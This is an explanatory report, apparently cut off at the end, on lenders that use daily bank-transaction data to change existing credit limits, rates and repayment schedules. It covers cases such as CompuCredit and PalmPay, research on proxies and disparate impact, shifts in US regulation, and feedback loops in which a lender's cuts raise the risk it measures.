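# Oversight of automated lending that changes credit terms using bank-transaction data

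## How lenders use bank transactions to change existing loans

Automated account management is the use of software to change the terms of credit that a borrower already has. A card issuer may use it to cut a credit limit, an app lender to change the day it collects payment, and a bank to lower an interest rate. A change that no person individually approves is an automatic adjustment. Lenders treat account management as separate from origination, the decision whether to grant a new loan or account and on what terms. An applicant who is refused can try another lender, but an existing borrower already owes the money and may have planned her month around terms that the lender can change.

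Lenders have traditionally monitored existing borrowers through credit bureaus, companies that collect records of people's debts and repayments. Antosz (2025), in *The value of cash flow data for better loan servicing*, puts the usual lag in those records at 30 to 45 days, long enough for a borrower to lose a job and miss a payment before the lender notices. Antosz writes for Plaid, a US company that sells lenders access to bank-account data and so has a commercial interest in pointing out this delay, but a bank account does show a missing wage on the day it was due.

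The usual US definition of alternative data comes from a 2019 joint statement by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and four agencies that supervise banks and credit unions (the Federal Reserve, FDIC, NCUA and OCC). It covers information that credit bureaus do not typically hold and that applicants do not customarily supply when they ask for credit. The Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025), an overview that Consumer Compliance Outlook reprinted in October 2026, divides such data into summary figures such as an average monthly balance, transaction-level data, and non-financial data such as a person's field of study or type of smartphone. Transaction-level data are the individual payments into and out of an account, each with its date, amount and counterparty. Lenders can use them to see where someone's money comes from, where it goes and on which days it runs out, whereas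 an average balance shows only roughly how much money the person has.

The five agencies viewed this kind of data fairly favorably. They reasoned that cash-flow records relate directly to a person's finances, that consumers can expressly permit their use, and that lenders can generally explain how they used them. But the agencies confined their statement to underwriting, the assessment of someone who wants a loan, although they listed servicing and account management among the uses they knew of. The Federal Reserve's overview also focuses on underwriting and makes the case for small loans to people who have no credit score. A good argument for letting a lender see an applicant's bank statements once does not by itself justify letting the lender read them every day afterwards.

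### From a late wage to a new limit

Suppose a borrower owes $1,600 on a credit card with a $2,000 limit and a 20% annual interest rate. She pays about $27 a month in interest, and her utilisation (the balance divided by the limit) is 80%. This month her pay arrives nine days late.

To react, the lender first needs to see the borrower's bank account, which it already can if she banks there. Otherwise, she consents to share the data through a company such as Plaid. With Plaid's *Servicing*, which became generally available on August 20, 2026, the lender subscribes a borrower once, and Plaid generates a new report every 24 hours until the lender ends the subscription. The report covers every account she has linked, and any she links later are added automatically. US credit-reporting law ties each use of such a report to a purpose. For example, lenders may fetch these reports to review or collect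 an existing account, but must order a separate report to decide on new credit.

Software then has to categorise each payment, for example as salary or a loan repayment, often from little more than a date, an amount and a line of abbreviated text. Monthly wages from a large employer are easier to identify than gig earnings, wage advances and buy-now-pay-later instalments, which Plaid uses AI to find, according to American Banker's *Plaid deploys AI to spot unconventional consumer cash-flow sources*.

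Data companies and lenders turn the categorised payments into features, the numbers that a risk model takes as input. Plaid supplies how often a borrower is paid, when it expects the next payment, counts of overdrafts and bounced payments over 30, 60 and 90 days, and total money in and out. A version for mortgage lenders adds counts of cash-advance and buy-now-pay-later payments. With the full list of transactions, a lender can also compute the number of days the balance was near zero, the total paid to betting firms, and the number of other lenders taking debits. For the borrower with the late wage, an expected pay date passes with no wage received, and the number of days near zero may begin to rise. Some of these features are less accurate than others, and some are proxies for traits, such as illness, that the lender does not record.

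A statistical model then turns the features into a risk score, usually an estimate of the chance that the borrower will default within a given period. Plaid sells a risk score, but its daily subscription includes only account and income reports, so a lender that wants a new score every day has to find its own model.

Lenders apply a decision rule after the score is calculated, and that rule can be crude. Plaid's older monitoring service sends an alert when it detects a low balance, a large deposit, an overdraft or a new loan payment. The low-balance trigger is $100, according to the documentation for Plaid's code library. Plaid's *Migrate from Cash Flow Updates* says the service will stop working in August 2027 and that its replacement does not yet offer equivalent alerts. The replacement delivers the whole report each day instead of a list of changes. Lenders will therefore define warning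 signs in their own code, where outsiders will have more trouble finding them.

Lenders can also respond to the same warning sign in very different ways. Antosz suggests that a missed payroll deposit could prompt a lender to contact the borrower and offer a restructured payment plan. Elsewhere in the same article, Antosz treats early signs of reduced income as a reason to cut a cardholder's limit, and presents the cut as limiting risk to both sides. A borrower whose pay is nine days late could therefore receive either response based on the same bank data.

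Whichever option the lender chooses, the borrower adapts by spending less, borrowing elsewhere, or paying on a different day, and her next report includes the result. The process is a feedback loop when the lender's response to measured risk changes the risk it measures next.

### Limits, schedules and rates

Credit limits are the loan term that lenders most visibly automate. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with about 135 million customers, has built 17 generations of models for raising limits, according to Nubank (2026). The bank decides each day whether to raise a customer's limit, according to its former technology chief, Vitor Olivier, cited in WhiteSight's *Nubank’s AI model rewrites credit underwriting*. The current model, nuFormer, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. It grew out of Nubank's purchase of Hyperplane, a start-up that trained such networks on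 financial transactions. By May 2026, the models were in production for credit cards in Brazil and Mexico and for unsecured loans in Brazil, according to Nubank's *Nu Holdings Ltd. Reports First Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026).

Nubank told investors that AI had helped it raise some clients' credit limits and that this had lifted third-quarter revenue and profit, as Bloomberg Government's *Nubank Says AI Helped the Firm Boost Clients’ Credit-Card Limits* (2025) reported. Its customers now hold US$11 billion in unused credit limits, while write-offs have stayed at 2.8% to 2.9% of the loan book. Stable write-offs are good evidence about the bank's losses but much weaker evidence about how customers with higher limits are faring, since a household can keep paying for a long time while cutting back on everything else.

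Repayment dates are easier to move than limits, and moving them can help. Antosz gives the example of a borrower whose income starts to arrive in the middle of the month, and whose lender offers to shift the due date to match. PalmPay, a Nigerian payments and lending app, takes a harsher approach, setting up automatic deductions from a borrower's linked bank account for overdue loans. Ibrahim Adekunle, a frequent user, told TechCabal in *How do banks and fintechs determine your credit worthiness?* that once a loan falls due, the app tries to debit his account almost every day and takes the money as soon as there is any. The due date in the contract doesn't change, but the actual payment date now depends on when money reaches the account, so a late wage may go to the lender before the borrower can pay rent.

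The clearest current example involving interest rates comes from South Korea, where software acts on the borrower's behalf. Korean borrowers can ask a lender for a lower rate when their finances improve, though the lender decides whether to grant it. Since February 26, 2026, a borrower can consent once to have a MyData company, a firm that gathers her financial records from several institutions, keep filing the request for her. Asia Business Daily's *One-Time Consent, Automatic Application* reported that 114 entities would take part in the first half of the year, that the government expected up to 168 billion won a year in additional interest savings, and that a lender must give specific reasons when it refuses. Naver, an internet company, was the first to offer this. A cut that its service obtains applies automatically from the next interest payment, according to Asia Business Daily's *Financial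 Regulator Opens the Door*; after a refusal, the service may advise the user to place more deposits with that lender. Applications, whether or not they were approved, rose 77% in the first half of 2026 from the previous half-year, according to Financial News' *Requests for Bank Rate Cuts Jump 77% in First Half* (2026).

Blessing Efiete, another Nigerian borrower, repaid a ₦15,000 PalmPay loan late. The app's next offer was ₦1,000, a drop from about $9.50 to 63 cents at the exchange rate TechCabal used. Efiete attributed the smaller offer to the late repayment and to low account use, saying, "I haven't done many transactions for almost a month now."

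Strictly speaking, this was an offer of a new loan and so belongs to origination, but for a regular user of app credit, a 93% smaller offer works as a limit cut. The World Bank describes loans that software approves within seconds and that typically last about four weeks. A first loan can be as small as 50 cents, and the amounts grow with each successful repayment. A regular user in effect has one revolving line that the lender reprices and resizes every month. TechCabal reports that lenders also use their data to set the interest rate and the repayment schedule, so a customer may get different rates for the same sum at different times.

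Efiete's second reason, low activity in a payments account, deserves more attention than the first, late repayment. Late repayment is a fact about the debt, whereas a quiet month may mean that the customer is short of money or that they used another account. An outsider also cannot tell how much weight the software gave to the quiet month.

### What the software maximises

Lenders seldom publish the rule that links a score to a limit. *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Reinforcement Learning* (Alfonso-Sánchez, Solano and colleagues, 2023) gives one detailed account, based on records from Rappi, a Latin American delivery app that also issues a credit card. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually settles on the policy that earns the most reward. Testing limits more or less at random on real cardholders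 would have treated them badly, and each result would have taken three months to arrive, so the researchers trained the program on a simulator of customer behaviour built from past records. For each of 11,101 customers who were up to date with their payments, the program could either keep the limit or raise it by a fixed percentage.

The reward for raising a limit is the expected profit with the increase minus the expected profit without it. For one customer over the next three months, expected profit after action *a* is:

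Profit(*a*) = 3 × *i* × *B*(*a*) × (1 − PD) − PD × LGD × [OB + CCF × (*L*(*a*) − OB)]

Here *i* is the monthly interest rate and *B*(*a*) is the average balance that the simulator predicts after the action. PD is the probability of default, and LGD, loss given default, is the share of the debt that the lender would not recover. OB is the current outstanding balance, *L*(*a*) is the limit after the action, and CCF, the credit conversion factor, is the share of the unused limit that a borrower is likely to spend before defaulting. The result is three months of interest, discounted for the chance of default, minus the provision, which is the money the lender sets aside against expected loss.

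In an illustrative use of this formula, the borrower with the late wage has a PD of 5%, an LGD of 80% and a CCF of 50%. Three months of interest on $1,600 come to $80, or $76 after the discount for default. The provision is 5% × 80% × ($1,600 + half of the unused $400), or $72, so the lender expects to make $4. If the nine-day gap in her pay raises the estimated PD to 8%, expected interest falls to $73.60, the provision rises to $115.20, and the account shows an expected loss of about $42, although her debt has not changed. Each $100 that the lender cuts from her unused limit would then save it $3.20 in provisions, compared with $2 before. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues did not let their program cut limits, and it used card records instead of bank transactions. But a daily feed of bank data would affect the formula through PD, and a lender that allowed cuts would find that the formula favours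 them whenever PD rises and the predicted balance does not change.

In simulation, the trained program earned more than the alternatives the researchers tried, including raising every limit and raising none. It raised limits for 19% of customers, favouring those who paid a higher interest rate and those who paid off more than 90% of what they owed. The researchers suggest it favoured the second group because people who pay in full might spend more with a higher limit and begin to pay interest.

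That is a sensible thing for a lender to want, but the formula represents the borrower only as a source of interest and a possible loss. It leaves out overdraft fees at her bank, what she owes to others, whether she can cover the rent, and whether she wanted more credit. Interest counts as a gain even when she struggles to pay it. Her probability of default (PD) is also fixed before the program acts, so the formula cannot reflect the possibility that raising or lowering her limit makes her more likely to default.

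Newer work has refined the method more than the goal. In *AI-Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit* (2025), Bousoulas and Grassitelli, who work at Advanzia Bank in Luxembourg, trained two programs on simulated German cardholders with weak credit records. Each program could leave a limit alone or raise it by up to 40% at a time, and the reward was again revenue minus loss. Revenue is the limit times utilisation times the interest rate, discounted for default. In their simulator, utilisation rises with the limit. It also rises with the probability of default because, they explain, subprime borrowers often use more of their credit under financial stress. Limits started between €100 and €500, and within two simulated years the programs had raised them to roughly €8,400 and €8,800.

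*PD* in that simulator follows a curve over time and does not respond to the limit. *Multi-Treatment-DML* (2025), a study of personal loans, addresses this by estimating how much a borrower's risk rises with the size of a limit increase. The rise was distinctly steeper for customers with middling credit than for those with good credit. The method went into a live credit system to improve long-term business returns. A lender using it would hold back an increase that was likely to push a customer into default, but would have no reason to hold back one that left the customer poorer and still paying.

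## What transaction data reveals, and whom it can disadvantage

The case for letting lenders read bank transactions is that they would refuse fewer people who would have repaid and lend to fewer who cannot. FinRegLab, a US non-profit that tests new kinds of financial data, has checked this. Its study *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025) began with linked credit bureau and bank records for 750,266 Americans who opened a new credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. It used only records from before each account opened to predict whether the borrower would default within a year. Default meant falling at least 90 days behind, going bankrupt, losing the collateral, or having the debt written off by the lender.

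The study compared logistic regression, the usual statistical method in credit scoring, with a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. Its main measure of accuracy was AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who did not default. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The study also simulated a cautious lender that rejects anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 3%.

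| Model | AUC | Share of applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, bureau data | 0.865 | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression, bureau and bank data | 0.868 | 65.7% |
| Machine learning, bureau data | 0.883 | 67.7% |
| Machine learning, bureau and bank data | 0.885 | 68.2% |

Bank data increased approvals only slightly. A lender that added it to an existing model could approve five more applicants in every 1,000, while one that kept its old data and switched to machine learning could approve 25 more. Bank data helped somewhat more when a lender had used only a conventional credit score, raising approvals by 10 in every 1,000 applicants.

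Bank data made the models more accurate for every group that Zhao and Cochran examined, whether they divided people by credit history, income or race. People with recent missed payments gained the most approvals. For people on low and moderate incomes, the clearest effect was fewer approvals of those who later defaulted. At the looser cut-offs that subprime lenders use, bank data raised approvals less or reduced them.

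People with little or no credit history are the most likely to gain from bank data. About 32 million US adults had no credit score in 2020, but Zhao and Cochran's study left out anyone without a score, and its sample leaned towards people with good credit and higher incomes. They think the gains would have been larger if the sample had included more of the people it missed, but they acknowledge that they cannot confirm this with their data. Everyone in the sample had obtained credit, so the study provides little evidence about people whom every lender refused. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, two large card issuers, supported the publication.

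Cash-flow data also made small-business underwriting more accurate, particularly for young firms and owners short of money, according to a study of more than 38,000 loans from two online lenders (FinRegLab, 2025).

All of this work concerns origination, and none of it tested how much more a lender learns by continuing to read the account after making the loan.

### Three meanings of one payment

A bank transaction can matter to a lender in three different ways, and arguments about this data often run them together.

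Some transactions are evidence of whether a borrower can repay. If wages arrive on the same day each month and £300 is left after rent and bills, the borrower can probably afford a £100 instalment. A direct debit that the bank returns unpaid suggests the opposite. In both cases, the link to repayment is clear enough for a lender to explain to the borrower.

A transaction can also be a proxy, a data item that stands in for a trait the lender does not record or may not use. A monthly disability benefit identifies its recipient as disabled about as clearly as a form would. Weaker proxies, such as spending at a shop that mainly sells one community's food, are more common. A proxy that helps predict default may still be a problem, because part of its predictive power may come from the trait behind it.

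Other transactions suggest that a borrower is vulnerable, meaning especially likely to suffer harm. A payment to a funeral director may show that a borrower has just lost her partner. She may still be able to repay but be too distressed to deal with a letter about her credit limit.

A single debit can be evidence about repayment, a clue to a legally protected characteristic, and a sign of vulnerability. Suppose a borrower starts paying $120 a week to a marriage counsellor. She has about $500 a month less for her debts, and she may have to run a household on one income if she separates from her husband, so the payment is some evidence about whether she will repay. It also suggests that she is married, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main US law against discrimination in lending, forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status. Finally, it suggests that her marriage is in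 trouble, which is the kind of life event that makes people vulnerable.

A pharmacy debit is harder to interpret. Regular pharmacy spending leaves less money for repayments. The bank record shows the shop and the amount but not the items, so the spending may mean that the borrower is ill, disabled or elderly, or only that she buys shampoo there. A default model cannot distinguish between these possibilities. It estimates only whether people with such payments have defaulted more often, and adjusts the borrower's score slightly up or down.

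The overlap extends even to well-regarded alternative data, such as rent payments and job history. The Federal Reserve cautioned in November 2026 that these records can act as a proxy and make lending decisions unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). They are also among the best available evidence that a person can repay, so a lender cannot solve the problem by sorting its data into safe and unsafe fields.

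### CompuCredit and the marriage counsellors

The marriage counsellor example comes from a real case. CompuCredit, an Atlanta company, marketed credit cards to Americans with poor credit records. Banks issued the cards, but CompuCredit set the terms, ran the accounts and bought the debts. In June 2008 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, sued the company in federal court. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008) covered several products. One of them, the Aspire Core Visa, is an early and well-documented example of software changing credit terms according to what borrowers bought.

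CompuCredit opened more than four million of these accounts. Its envelopes advertised a credit line of up to $3,250, and the letter that came with the card told customers to use their credit "whenever and wherever you want!" In practice they could use only half of the limit until the fourth month. Meanwhile, the FTC alleged, a "behavioral" scoring model reviewed how they used the card and lowered limits after certain transactions. One trigger was taking a cash advance, which CompuCredit had promoted as a main benefit of the card. The others were payments to these kinds of business:

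- direct marketing merchants
- marriage counsellors
- personal counsellors
- tyre retreading and repair shops
- bars and nightclubs
- pool and billiard halls
- pawnshops
- massage parlours

Some of these transactions are obviously linked to money trouble. A person who uses a pawnshop is often short of cash, and someone who retreads an old tyre may be unable to afford a new one. But retreading is also the thriftier choice, and it lets the borrower keep driving to work. The model also penalised people for seeking help from counsellors.

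According to the complaint, CompuCredit in some cases cut a customer's limit below what the customer already owed and then charged a fee for being over the limit. A customer who owed $1,600 on a $2,000 limit could be charged this fee without making another purchase if the limit was cut below $1,600.

Customers had little chance of knowing about the scoring. Until early 2005, the company did not disclose in its mailings that it might lower a limit because of how a customer used the card. It then added a sentence, in the middle of a page of dense small print, reserving the right to change limits based on factors including "behavior scoring". The sentence did not name the kinds of business that affected the score.

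The FTC accused CompuCredit of deception, arguing that the company had advertised a credit limit and a list of uses for the card without adequately disclosing that some of those uses would reduce the limit. The FTC did not allege that the scoring was discriminatory or that lenders are barred from judging people by where they shop. CompuCredit defended its scoring as normal industry practice.

CompuCredit settled in December 2008 without admitting it had broken the law. The FTC estimated that customers would receive more than $114 million in account credits, mostly reversed fees, and another $3.7 million in cash. The company also agreed to pay a $2.4 million penalty to the FDIC, a bank regulator. The orders banned misrepresentations about available credit and required card offers to state restrictions on the initial limit as prominently as the limit itself. None of the terms the FTC announced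 stopped the company from scoring customers by their purchases, so a lender could have read the settlement as permission to continue the practice with better disclosure.

### What the Federal Reserve found in 2010

In a 2009 law on credit cards, Congress told the Federal Reserve to find out how common the practice was. The resulting *Report to the Congress on Reductions of Consumer Credit Limits* surveyed the 100 largest card issuers and 75 smaller ones. Answering was compulsory because issuers with something to hide might otherwise not have responded.

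The survey asked issuers whether they had adjusted limits using the identity, type or location of the shop, the items and prices, or the customer's mortgage lender. Only six said they had done so at any time in the previous three years, and two were still doing so in November 2009. Those two had about 53 million active accounts between them, reviewed about 35 million in ways that could have involved this information, and cut the limits of about 340,000 customers that month. Shopping or mortgage-lender information contributed to fewer than 1,900 of those cuts. Over the 25 months before the survey, the use of this information affected about 320,000 customers.

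These figures contradict CompuCredit's claim that everyone did it, but the count is probably too low. Issuers identified affected customers from the notices they had sent explaining each cut, which give at most four main reasons. If a visit to a pawnshop was the fifth most important factor in a customer's score, that customer was not counted. Issuers also told the Federal Reserve that bad publicity had deterred them from using some of this information, and November 2009 came after the CompuCredit case and a congressional hearing. The monthly average over the longer period was nearly 13,000 customers, well above the November figure.

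Congress had also asked whether the practice harmed minority and low-income cardholders. The Federal Reserve could not tell, because Regulation B, which implements ECOA, bars card issuers from collecting customers' race or ethnicity, and issuers seldom hold up-to-date incomes. Credit bureau files, which the staff could link to race, do not record why a limit fell. The Center for Responsible Lending, a US consumer group, objected that the staff could have examined the question further even with limited data. Its *Analysis of Federal Reserve Research on Behavioral Scoring* (2010) also criticised the survey for covering only changes to harsher terms, since a lender can discriminate in choosing whose rates to lower or limits to raise.

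The Federal Reserve advised Congress to weigh the costs of a ban, which might prevent useful innovations in managing risk. The practice was rare in 2009, but that is poor evidence about lending now, because a card issuer then saw mainly purchases made with its own card, usually as a broad category such as "grocery stores". A lender with a daily bank feed can see the wages, benefits, rent, and payments to every other lender that pass through the linked accounts.

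### Traits hidden in ordinary payments

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh have tested how much personal information bank records reveal. *The Double-edged Sword Of Big Data And Information Technology For The Disadvantaged* (Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos, 2023) uses 180 million transactions from about 100,000 people who had applied to a British lender for small loans, typically £500 to £1,000. The lender assesses applicants by their bank records and does not use credit scores. Most applicants worked in the public sector, 74% were women, and as a group they were poorer than average.

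The researchers turned the transactions into measures such as average balance, days overdrawn and spending on groceries, and trained models to predict each applicant's sex and whether they had a child, had a disability or were a carer. The lender had recorded sex. For the other three traits, the researchers used receipt of child, disability or carer benefits as a proxy. One machine-learning method reached an AUC of 0.92 for every trait except disability, for which it reached 0.86. The best model in the US study predicted default with an AUC of 0.885, though on different people and with different data. Kim and colleagues conclude that leaving protected traits out of the data does not make a lender's decisions fair.

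The conclusion is right, but the figures overstate what a lender with no record of these traits could work out, because the models could use some of the traits to predict the others. In predicting sex, whether the applicant had a child carried 61% of the weight, while the most useful spending category, fashion and beauty, carried about 1%. In predicting who had a child, the applicant's recorded sex carried 49%, according to Kim and colleagues' feature table. A lender that had never recorded sex would not have that clue. But it could identify a parent, a carer or a disabled person who receives benefits without a model, because the payments appear in the account.

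A high AUC also does not mean that the model labels individuals correctly. About 8% of applicants received disability benefits, and the model was right about 77% of the time, so it mislabelled about 23 people in every 100. At most about eight of those were disabled people it missed, so at least about 15 were wrongly labelled as disabled. If a lender's software treats people labelled as disabled worse, it will also harm some borrowers who are not disabled.

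The researchers also used software to sort applicants into five groups by their finances, without giving it their age or sex. One group, 29% of all applicants, was almost entirely women, many with children. Their average balance was £89 and they were overdrawn about eight days a month. The best-off group had an average balance of £662 and was overdrawn one day a month. Yet after essential spending, the two groups had similar amounts left, £824 and £878 a month, because benefits made up for the women's lower wages.

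These women had among the most irregular salaries of the five groups but among the steadiest total incomes, so software that tracks only wages would repeatedly flag them for missing pay. Counting benefits as income would be more accurate and fairer, but the software would then have to use the payments that reveal who is a parent or disabled. In this case, hiding the sensitive data from the model would hurt the people the rule is supposed to protect.

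Gambling is another ambiguous signal. People in the sample who gambled more tended to have more disposable income, and the researchers suggest that many were betting with money left over after paying their bills. The total paid to betting firms may still predict financial trouble for some of them, but a lender that cut credit limits at the first bet would be acting on a stereotype.

In a later version of the study, *The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and AI for the Disadvantaged*, Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos also ranked applicants by predicted financial trouble, as a lender might. Groups still differed in their chances of acceptance, even though the ranking did not use protected traits. The researchers had no repayment records, so they could not tell how much of the difference reflected a real difference in who would repay.

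### Putting a number on unequal treatment

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026), a Southern European study, has the repayment data that the Edinburgh researchers lacked. It used 20,000 applications to a digital lender, 15.2% of which ended in default within a year. It compared a disadvantaged group, defined by ethnic and economic background together, with other applicants. No model received those traits as inputs.

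The main measure was the disparate-impact ratio, the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the comparison group. If a lender approves 40% of applicants in the disadvantaged group and 60% in the comparison group, the ratio is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. People who test credit models often use the same threshold, although it is not a legal limit for lenders.

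| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio | Approvals per 100 in the disadvantaged group, if 60 per 100 in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 | 40 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 | 35 |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 | 50 |

Adversarial debiasing trains the credit model against a second model that predicts each applicant's group from the credit model's output, and rewards the credit model when that prediction is wrong. Reweighing, a simpler correction, gives some past applicants more weight in training so that group and outcome are no longer correlated. Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011.

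The debiased model was more accurate than the old logistic regression and had smaller disparities. The neural network without debiasing was the most accurate of the three, but also the most unequal. A lender replacing a simple model with a modern one could therefore keep about half of the gain in accuracy and still reduce disparities, despite the common belief that lenders must choose between accuracy and fairness.

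A low ratio does not by itself prove that a model is unfair, because the groups may differ in how often they default. Alcarva therefore also compared only applicants who would have repaid, so that differences in default could not explain a gap in approvals. With logistic regression, the disadvantaged group's approval rate in this comparison was 16.5 percentage points lower.

The result comes from one lender and from decisions on new applications. The ratio can mislead when a lender applies it to existing accounts, where bad outcomes are rarer. If software cuts the credit limits of 4% of one group and 2% of another, 96% and 98% keep their limits. The ratio of those shares is a reassuring 0.98, even though people in the first group are twice as likely to have their limits cut. A tester should therefore compare the share of each group whose limits were cut.

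### The US retreat from disparate impact

Until recently, a US lender with a ratio like 0.58 would have risked violating the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Regulators read the act as forbidding disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait. They also read it as forbidding disparate impact, which means disadvantaging a protected group through a neutral practice, unless the lender had a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Lenders therefore tested both whole models and individual variables, as Zhao and Cochran describe.

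A CFPB rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026. The CFPB argued mainly that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" listed traits but lacks the language about adverse effects that the Supreme Court relied on when it recognised disparate-impact claims under employment and housing law. The rule also followed an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to drop disparate-impact liability wherever they could, on the ground that it pushes businesses to consider race to balance their numbers.

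Consumer and civil-rights groups replied that Congress meant ECOA to cover discriminatory effects as well as intent. When Congress expanded the law in 1976, committee reports said that courts should apply the effects test from employment law, and Regulation B had referred to that test since 1977. The groups also had a practical objection, which is strongest for automated lending. If the law covers only intentional discrimination, most of the proxies in this section fall outside it. A model that lowers limits after certain payments has no motive for a court to look for, unlike a bank manager who dislikes an applicant's ethnicity, and its developers may have wanted only to predict default.

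Lenders still may not use a proxy on purpose to disadvantage a protected group. Claims based on effects also survive in several places:

- The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. It would apply to a home-equity credit line, but not to an ordinary credit card.
- Borrowers can still argue in court that ECOA itself covers disparate impact. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which cuts against the CFPB's new interpretation as much as it did against the old one.
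- Some states have their own rules. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact regulations in December 2025 that include lending. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that included harm to Black and Hispanic applicants from its AI underwriting.

Protection for borrowers with unsecured cards or app loans therefore depends heavily on where they live. The United Kingdom's Equality Act still bans indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact. It also covers disability, which ECOA does not list. EU law bans indirect discrimination based on sex or ethnic origin in services such as lending.

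### Vulnerable borrowers whom group tests miss

Even the strictest version of these laws would not cover many of the people automatic adjustments can hurt. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending, defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not take enough care. It considers four factors: health, life events such as bereavement or job loss, resilience (the ability to absorb a shock), and capability, which includes confidence with money and digital services.

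The definition of vulnerability overlaps with discrimination law but is much wider. An older FCA list of risk factors, which Kim and colleagues restate, includes disability and age, which the Equality Act protects. It also includes low income, high debt, caring for someone, poor English, divorce and redundancy, which are not protected traits in themselves. Unlike ethnicity, vulnerability can also come and go. A borrower's need for care from a lender may change in a day if she loses her job.

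A test that compares protected groups can show no difference even when a system's credit cuts fall mostly on vulnerable people. Suppose a lender has 1,000 male and 1,000 female borrowers, and 100 people in each group have just lost their jobs. In each group, the lender's software cuts the credit limits of 80 of the newly unemployed and 20 of the other 900. Because 10% of men and 10% of women have their limits cut, a test for sex discrimination shows no difference. Yet 80% of the newly unemployed have their limits cut, compared with about 2% of everyone else.

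A lender could fairly argue that a risk model is meant to take missing wages into account, since people without wages are more likely to default. There is no good reply to this in discrimination law, and perhaps there should not be one. The FCA's definition draws attention to what the lender does next, since the harm to the borrower depends on whether it cuts her credit limit or offers her smaller payments.

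Bank data is quite good at identifying people in financial difficulty. In the Edinburgh sample, 48% of applicants could not have absorbed an unexpected £100 bill in most months, and 28% had at least one direct debit returned in an average month. The models predicted both conditions about three months ahead, with AUCs close to 0.9, but they can still miss people. Kim and colleagues point out that a person who is never overdrawn may be worse off than one who often is, because her bank may have refused her an overdraft. They also warn that predatory lenders can use the same predictions to find customers who cannot afford to repay.

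## How an automatic change can raise the risk it responds to

When a borrower defaults after a lender's software cuts her credit limit, the lender's records don't show whether the cut helped cause the default. If she had lost her job, she might have defaulted on any terms, and the software's forecast was correct. But if the cut contributed, the lender is part of a feedback loop in which its own response raised the risk. The lender will probably conclude that its software was right in either case.

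To tell a loop from a correct forecast, a lender has to compare what happened with what would have happened if it had left the account alone. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) defines the deployment effect as the difference between outcomes with a prediction model in use and outcomes without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one borrower, but a lender can estimate the difference for a large group by leaving some randomly chosen accounts unchanged (a holdout group). Often, some of the extra defaults will be due to lost jobs and the rest to the lender's reaction.

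A feedback loop can also lower risk. If a cut in credit stops a borrower from running up a debt she could never repay, her measured risk will be lower at the next assessment.

### Four routes from a change to higher risk

The borrower from the earlier example owes $1,600 on a card with a $2,000 limit and a 20% interest rate. Suppose the lender reacts to her late wage by raising the rate to 30%, in a country where it may do so on an existing balance. Her interest goes up by about $160 a year. If she pays $50 a month, the part of each payment that reduces the debt falls from about $23 to $10. A limit cut would instead take away credit she was counting on for emergencies. If she then can't pay to repair her car, she may lose shifts at work.

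A change can also raise a borrower's measured risk when her behaviour has not changed. Cutting her limit from $2,000 to $1,700 lifts her utilisation from 80% to 94%, although she has borrowed nothing new. There is some reason for credit models to treat high utilisation as a warning. FICO, the company behind the main US credit score, found that people using at least 70% of their available credit went on to have serious repayment problems 20 to 50 or more times as often as people using less. But people usually reach 70% by borrowing, so a model that applies the same pattern to someone whose limit was cut is treating the lender's decision as the borrower's behaviour.

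The effect of a cut depends on how much of her limit she was already using. FICO found that limit cuts barely moved the scores of cardholders with no recent warning signs on their credit reports, but those people had low balances and a median score of 760. A borrower already using 80% of her limit has much less room to absorb a cut. The lender could remove this feedback loop from its own model by calculating utilisation against her old limit for a while after a cut.

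Lenders can also lose the evidence that would show they were wrong. If the lender stops her from using her last $400 of credit, it will never learn whether she would have repaid it. If it refuses her a new loan, it gets no repayment record at all. This can happen even if her actual risk stays the same. The lender never tests its belief about people with late wages, and builds that belief into its next model.

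Finally, other lenders may react to the cut. Her higher utilisation appears on her credit report, but the CFPB's *New report explores the impact of credit card line decreases on consumers* notes that the credit report does not show whether the cut reflected her risk or the lender's own plans. A second card issuer may cut her limit because the first one did. If she borrows from an app lender to fill the gap, every lender that reads her bank data will see the new repayments.

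When several lenders cut a borrower's credit limit at once, they may all be responding to the same lost job. A loop begins only when one lender treats another's cut as evidence of risk. If the lenders all buy the same risk model, she also can't get an independent assessment from any of them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines the objection that a shared algorithm can shut the same person out everywhere. In the version it takes from the philosopher Kathleen Creel, the people shut out have a reasonable complaint only if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce the exclusion rather than shift it to others.

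### A simple model of the spiral

The size of a loop depends on how strongly the lender reacts and how strongly the borrower's risk reacts back. A one-line model captures this:

r(t+1) = s + gk × r(t)

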